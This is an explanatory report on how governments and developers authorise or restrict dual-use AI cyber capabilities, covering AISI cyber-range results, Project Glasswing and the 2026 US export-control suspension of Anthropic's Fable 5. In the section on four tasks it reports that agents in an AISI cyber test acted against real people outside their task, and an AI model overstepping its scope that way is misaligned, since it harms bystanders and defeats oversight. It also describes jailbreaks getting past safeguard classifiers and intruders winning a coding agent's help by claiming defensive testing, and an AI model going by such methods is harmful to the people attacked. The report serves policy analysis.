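# Institutions that authorise and restrict dual-use AI

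## What is a dual-use AI capability, and what does it mean to authorise or restrict one?

Dual-use technology has more than one kind of use, traditionally civilian and military. Export officials have long applied the label to machine tools, chemicals and encryption software. In the 2020s governments began to apply it to artificial intelligence, above all to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies build them, including the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A frontier model writes code, summarises documents and answers questions about chemistry for anyone with an account. Some of these abilities also help people attack computer networks or design weapons.

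A government may therefore want hospitals, software firms and its own armed forces to have a capability soon, but want criminals and hostile states never to get it. Regulators, export-control offices, defence ministries and testing institutes each hold some of the powers needed to pursue these conflicting aims. How well any of them could achieve both depends on exactly what it would be permitting or forbidding.

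### Two senses of dual use

In the older sense, dual-use technologies are "innovations with both civilian and military applications", a definition that Viveros Álvarez quotes in *Piercing the Veil* from a United Nations advisory committee on human rights. Export-control law uses this sense. Its usual international source is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on which goods and software need an export licence, according to *Double-edged tech*, a brief of about 2024 from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

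The other sense contrasts protective uses with harmful ones, whether or not the military is involved. CFG notes that American rules on pathogen research use the term this way, for work that could affect public health, crops or the environment as well as national security. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) recounts a common example, in which a model that scientists use to look for medicines proposed 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. The essay adds that existing controls on chemical agents would hinder anyone who tried to make these weapons.

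Whether a use is military is a separate question from whether it is harmful. An army that uses a model to find security flaws in its own logistics software is using it for a military and protective purpose, while a ransomware gang's use is harmful without being military. Laws have not settled on either sense of "dual-use". A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, classed general-purpose models as dual-use because they might help with biological weapons or the exploitation of software. The European Union's AI Act does not classify models that way, and it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.

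Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer, thinks separate civilian and military governance has become untenable. Her examples show civilian products passing into military use. The Starlink satellite network, which normally provides household broadband, carried Ukrainian military communications, and US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. These examples do not by themselves show that one institution should govern both spheres.

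### A capability, a user and a purpose

The discovery of software vulnerabilities shows why the product is often the wrong thing to govern. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as read a database or run commands. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where it mishandles its input, and tries inputs until one works. Code that uses the mistake is called an exploit. Defenders and attackers do much the same work up to this point. The defender then reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, while the attacker uses it to break in.

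Finding software vulnerabilities no longer takes much skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. Otto reported it, but someone else using the same models could have kept it secret or sold it.

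In October 2026, a single discovery helped both defenders and attackers within a day. Two security groups, one using OpenAI's models and the other using its own, found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites run on, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*. The PHP Foundation announced the flaws and promised a patch. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, the details leaked more than twelve hours before the patch was due, partly because a video was accidentally released. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

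An authority that wants to let people repair software flaws but stop them from using those flaws to break in has to consider the capability (finding and exploiting flaws), the user (a reporter, a bank, a gang) and the purpose. Purpose is the hardest to check. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, cites intruders who built an attack around a commercial coding agent and got the model's help by claiming the work was defensive testing. The product still matters because a licence or access rule has to apply to something, but its name alone is little guide to the risk.

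### What the tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how much of a cyberattack an AI model can carry out alone. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to break into. AISI describes one of them, "The Last Ones", as a corporate network of 4 subnets and about 20 hosts. The model starts with access to the network and a set of standard hacking tools, and must steal data from a protected internal database. This requires it to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the range is scored on 32 steps in 9 milestones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20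 hours to complete it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. It was the first model to complete the test. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody defended the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

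By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system and that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A rule that named only the April version of Mythos Preview would have missed both the later version and GPT-5.5 within weeks.

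AISI also tracks the length of the narrower cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend too. The estimate rests on few long tasks, and AISI does not offer it as a forecast. Even so, a licensing procedure that took six months would have trouble keeping up with growth at this rate.

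AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the newest results, dated 1 December 2026, on a harder range that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the range's design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. It represents a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that blocks malicious activity on each machine). The models had to recover the hashed password of the research domain's administrator, and AISI told them only that objective, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

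OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

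These figures need some discounting. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the technical protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. No security team watched the network, and one of the usual Windows protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons. AISI also admitted that a misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This weakens any claim about breaking in from outside, but has much less effect on the finding about what the models can do once inside. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's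 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Other testers have had more mixed results. In June *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, found that frontier systems were far from reliable as attackers. Their results varied greatly from run to run, and they left warning signs when defences responded. Zero Energy's unbroken run of successes has since superseded the finding about reliability, at least on one network, but we can't tell from it whether defenders would have noticed warning signs, because none were present. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier.

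### What the same skill does for defenders

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing. This is an example of trusted access, which means releasing a capability only to vetted users, under conditions. Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. In one version of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

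Most of these are the company's own numbers, but outsiders checked some. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as serious.

Fixing the flaws went far more slowly than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In November the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes from seven months of the project, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. His count was evidently narrower than Anthropic's, since Mozilla's fixes alone exceed his total, and Anthropic had warned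 that some maintainers patch without a public notice. Both counts still show a large gap between finding and fixing. A government that wants the model used for protection has to ensure that someone pays for the patches, as well as letting defenders use the model.

### The levers

A lever is a specific power an institution has to permit, speed up, set conditions on or prevent the use of a capability. The table shows how twelve levers apply to vulnerability discovery. The third column gives the sphere whose institutions normally hold each lever, though countries differ.

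| Lever | Effect on vulnerability discovery | Sphere | Kind of institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorising** | | | |
| Licence | Permits a developer to release a model, or a user to run it | Civilian | Regulator |
| Certification | Attests that a model or its safeguards meet a standard | Civilian | Standards body, accredited assessor |
| Trusted access | Opens the capability to vetted defenders | Shared | Developer, alone or with a government |
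| Procurement | Buys the capability for government networks or operations | Shared | Civilian purchasing agency, defence ministry |
| Funding | Pays for scanning and for patches | Shared | Research funder, defence research agency |
| Computing power | Supplies machines for scanning at scale | Shared | Public computing programme, cloud company |
| **Restricting** | | | |
| Conditions | Require logging, monitoring, safeguards or limits on users | Shared | Regulator, developer, government customer |
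| Refusal | Denies a release or an application for access | Civilian | Regulator, developer |
| Recall | Withdraws a model or a permission already given | Civilian | Regulator, developer |
| Export control | Requires a licence before technology goes to foreign recipients | Shared | Trade ministry, with defence and foreign ministries |
| Sanctions | Forbid dealings with a named person, firm or state | Civilian | UN Security Council, finance or foreign ministry |
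| Exclusion from contracts | Bars a supplier from defence work | Military | Defence ministry |

In the table, "refusal" means that an authority or company turns down an applicant. A model's refusal to answer a harmful request is a safeguard and belongs under "conditions".

Trusted access comes closest to governing the combination of capability, user and purpose, and in Glasswing a private company controlled that access. A state can also supply computing power to a research programme or withhold it, as the United States set out to do in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An institution can even use the threat of exclusion to try to loosen the limits on a model. According to Viveros Álvarez, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a ground for keeping a company out of defence contracts, because Anthropic would not drop its safety measures.

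### Served, published and internal models

Several of these controls work only on a model that its developer serves over the internet. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on the company's machines, and users send requests to the model. The company can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also give different users different capabilities from the same weights. OpenAI applies stricter limits on cyber assistance to accounts it judges to be higher risk, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts certain safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. Recall is also possible, and the best-known case is the US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. However, users can sometimes get around refusals with tricks called jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that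 used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still got through.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them, run them privately and try to train the safeguards away. Nobody can then recall the weights because, unlike nuclear material, they can be copied without limit. Export control is also weak here because, as CFG points out, both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation leave out software that is "generally available to the public". An effective decision to authorise or restrict a model therefore has to come before publication. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one with published weights) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared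 a week after Moonshot announced the model. Such an assessment can warn defenders, but it cannot prevent a release.

Haigh, drawing on AISI's reporting, puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind the frontier and expects them to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. If he is right, restricting the leading models gives defenders some months, and the value of the restriction depends on how many patches they finish in that time.

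When a company uses a model only internally, there is no sale to license and no public release to recall. Export rules apply only if the technology reaches a foreign recipient, which under American law can include a foreign employee. The developer imposes most of the restrictions. OpenAI, for example, monitors what GPT-6 Astra does in internal use and runs an evaluation that can block a model before staff may use it. A government without a right to inspect such a model learns only what the company chooses to disclose about it.

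### Four tasks

Authorising or restricting a capability requires someone to evaluate it, decide what to allow, enforce the decision and hear appeals against it. These four tasks take different skills, and different bodies can do them.

Evaluating means finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It takes technical staff and access to the model, preferably before release, and it carries risks of its own. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, outside the scope of their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and monitoring, and resumed most of the work by the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

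Whoever decides must weigh the test results against other considerations, which no test can do. A power company that wants to check its own network and a ministry that fears theft of the model may reasonably want opposite decisions based on the same Zero Energy result. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer made the decision. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month, having rated it "Critical", a level of cyber danger in its own safety framework. On 1 December AISI published its results, which it said supported that rating.

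Enforcing a restriction requires the power to close an account, stop a shipment or fine a company, and a way to detect breaches. A testing institute may have neither. A developer has both for the service it runs, but loses them when it publishes the model's weights.

Appeals matter because the other three tasks can go wrong. A security researcher whom an automated system flags as high risk can at first complain only to the company that flagged her. When a defence ministry excludes a supplier, the ministry is both customer and judge. Both the researcher and the supplier need someone independent of the first decision to review the evidence. In cyber cases, that evidence may include working instructions for a break-in, so the reviewer must also be able to keep it secret.

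## What happened when the United States suspended and readmitted a model in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes the order as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The department housed the government's testers, issued the order and threatened penalties, and Anthropic had no obvious place to appeal.

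### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

According to two people close to Anthropic, the government knew the release was coming. One told Axios that the company had given notice several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The other said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

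On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that weekend that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

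Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in a Bloomberg report that News Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

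A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered people working in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### The return

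Anthropic negotiated over the next two weeks, with its technical staff meeting officials almost daily, according to Dawn. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

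Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing.

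Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because Anthropic and the government could control its risk by choosing its users. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account and depended on the safeguards that Amazon had called into question.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad. So the government kept some influence over trusted access even after the licence requirement ended.

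### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check the product, destination and customer against the rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that no such restriction had applied to the use of Anthropic's models.

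BIS can act without changing the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a named company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Commerce had not previously used a letter on this scale, against every foreign customer.

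The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, this legally counts as an export to Canada. The rule exists because engineers can take what they learn back to their home country without shipping anything.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out:

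- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

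Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

### Is serving a model an export?

Users of Fable 5 received the model's answers but not a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this kind of access probably falls outside the export rules, at least for users inside the United States.

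The essay starts from the text of the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users do not see its weights, its source code or a description of its architecture. On this reading, Commerce could probably stop Anthropic from giving the model's weights to a foreign employee, but it had no authority to stop a foreign national in Chicago from asking the model a question.

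The government could reply that access lets people copy the model indirectly through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

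*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a reading more favourable to the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could be such information, so each dangerous answer to a foreign user might be a separate export. This reading avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. To justify a ban on all access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

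Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority for the order "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, published later, notes that Lutnick did not use the theory about outputs. In his letter, he restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

BIS's record also supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on BIS's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if its supporters thought BIS already had that power. This evidence doesn't settle the question,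 because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has, but Commerce was relying on the less natural reading of its own rules.

### The limits on judicial review

It was also hard to put these arguments to a judge, because export controls are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law people usually use to challenge American agencies. The APA lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. Under section 4821 of title 50, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), functions under the export-control statute "shall not be subject to" most of the APA, with two exceptions. The parts that do not apply include section 553, on public notice and comment for new rules, and sections 701 to 706, on judicial review.

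The exemption is older than the 2018 act. In 1991 ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, wrote that under a similar clause in the earlier export statute, licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable". That statute later lapsed, and presidents continued the controls under an emergency-powers law with no such clause. During the lapse, the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, found that review under the APA was available. Congress restored the exemption in the 2018 act.

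Section 4821 refers only to the APA, so a challenger can still argue that an agency acted wholly outside its statute or violated the Constitution, though such claims are usually harder to win. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The company, which builds litigation software on Anthropic's models and had employees in Canada, asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

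Under section 4821, a judge might consider whether Commerce had any power over access to a model. It would be much harder to get a judge to consider whether Commerce had good evidence, gave adequate reasons or should have chosen a narrower order. The Fable 5 order was most open to criticism on those three points.

### What the two sides disputed

Lutnick's letter stated a legal finding that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but it did not include the facts behind that finding. Officials gave a partial explanation in posts and interviews. Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market passed the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model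 at that level would have to go through the government.

Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The claim rests only on Semafor's unnamed sources, and the outlet could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with the company.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of Amazon's findings. In a statement on 12 June, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. After two more weeks of work, it reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could match the findings in Amazon's report. It added that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable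 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's safeguards use smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. Someone who gets past the edge of this margin has defeated a safeguard, but may have gained nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Anthropic said Amazon's finding was in this category.

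Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but some outside experts also supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many people in the security industry wanted to use the models, so their support is better evidence of demand than of how risky the models were.

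Both sides could have been right about their main point. Amazon's results may have been ordinary, as Anthropic said, and the model behind the safeguards may also have been more dangerous than any other on sale, as the government said. The remaining disagreement would then be about whether one narrow bypass made a broad one likely. Nobody had published an answer, and the two sides had no agreed scale for measuring it.

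### What CAISI tested and what Anthropic promised

The government had its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The revision was a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

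This description of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which gave no figures or methods for the test. If accurate, it supports the company's case more than the government's, because CAISI's praise covered the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick issued the order. That does not prove the order was unnecessary, since strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but it makes it more important to know what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

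Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He did not say what CAISI had tested or when. Amazon contacted the government on Thursday evening and the order went out the next afternoon, so any official study of Amazon's finding took less than a day.

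Anthropic made four commitments when the order ended:

1. **Early access.** It will give designated government partners expanded access before release to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from Anthropic's staff.
2. **Information.** It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide its threat reports before publication.
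3. **Research.** It will create teams for joint work on AI security and set aside computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's undertakings in more general terms, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these undertakings concerns users' nationality. The order's legal ground was foreign military intelligence, and stronger safeguards do reduce what a foreign spy could get from Fable 5. Yet after 1 July a foreign national could use the model just as before, which suggests that officials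 had worried mainly about the safeguards and had used export law because it was the quickest power they had.

### Speed, precision and cost

The order was fast. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's warning, and the models were offline about five hours later. Such speed matters when cyber capabilities grow as quickly as AISI found, and few other American procedures could have matched it.

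Commerce acted this quickly partly by skipping review. Kessler told the hearing that the order had not gone through the interagency process for licence applications, which includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and that "is informed" letters do not require it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had complied with the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler's answer addresses the procedure for "is informed" letters, but it does not explain why Commerce can also rely on section 4817 without following that section's process.

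The order came quickly but was poorly targeted. The stated concern was military intelligence in a few countries, and Anthropic already prohibited access from China. But the order covered every foreign person, including those in allied countries, and in practice cut off Americans' access too. According to Nextgov, those affected included the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, which was using the latest Mythos build. Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could also keep the model from some of the Anthropic researchers needed to repair it. Lutnick did not exempt the company's foreign staff until 26 June.

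The suspension also harmed defenders. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their own systems. This is an exaggeration, since would-be attackers lost Fable 5 too. Losing the best tool for 18 days may also have harmed defenders less than it suggests, because maintainers under Glasswing were already patching flaws far more slowly than Mythos found them, and Opus 4.8 and rival models remained available. The suspension probably did the most harm to organisations that could fix their own code quickly and to businesses, such as Legion, that had built a product on Fable 5.

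A narrower option may have been available. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on its list, once it has identified the technical features of concern. All developers would then know the threshold. This would take longer than a letter and would not by itself settle whether remote access is an export.

### The route back

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the company got its models back by negotiating until he changed his mind. This worked reasonably quickly and gave both sides room to settle on a technical repair. However, it left other companies with little to learn from. The members of Congress had asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. On the evening the order ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was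 still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

The approval was also conditional, as Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic's customers had no part in the process, although the order interrupted a service they had contracts for.

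Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. A government could use such a scale to decide when to suspend a model and when to readmit it. The companies are drafting a scale that would be applied to their own products, so officials would need the expertise to check the scores themselves.

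### Was the suspension prudent or arbitrary?

Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for caution in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, officials who think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. A government can reverse a needless suspension in a few weeks, but it can't undo an attack or take back a capability that someone has already copied. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that if people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a national-security risk large enough that governments would intervene if another technology posed it.

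Anthropic's defence works only under the first of two approaches that Hoefer (2026) distinguishes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something that other tools do not, whereas under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is reason enough. The capability-based approach is easier to administer because officials need not know what every other model can do. Hoefer thinks it deserves more respect than its critics give it, since proof that a capability is new may arrive too late, but he warns that nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive.

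One argument that the suspension was arbitrary is that Commerce published no standard by which Anthropic or anyone else could tell why this model had failed. Anthropic said that weaker models that anyone could buy produced the same results. The company was also in court with the Pentagon over its exclusion from defence contracts. Sacks denied that the suspension was connected to that dispute, but Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a fair statutory process.

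Some evidence counts against the suspicion of a vendetta. The official who spoke to Axios said Mythos was treated differently because it was more capable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, although only Anthropic received an order. Lutnick's later remarks support the suspicion. In September, Axios asked him whether he trusted Amodei (*Lutnick*, 2026). He replied, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had "done what we asked". A test of that kind gives developers little guidance on how to satisfy the department.

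The argument for acting before the facts are clear weakens as the facts come in. By 15 June government and company experts were meeting, and Anthropic had seen what it took to be Amazon's report. Suspending Fable 5 for several days and then publishing the reasons would have kept most of the benefit of caution. The two-week suspension of Mythos 5 is harder to defend, because the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted users. Lutnick's second letter used the same legal powers as the first to let named organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5. He could have attached a list of permitted organisations to the original order on 12 June, starting with the government's agencies and the partners Anthropic had already vetted.

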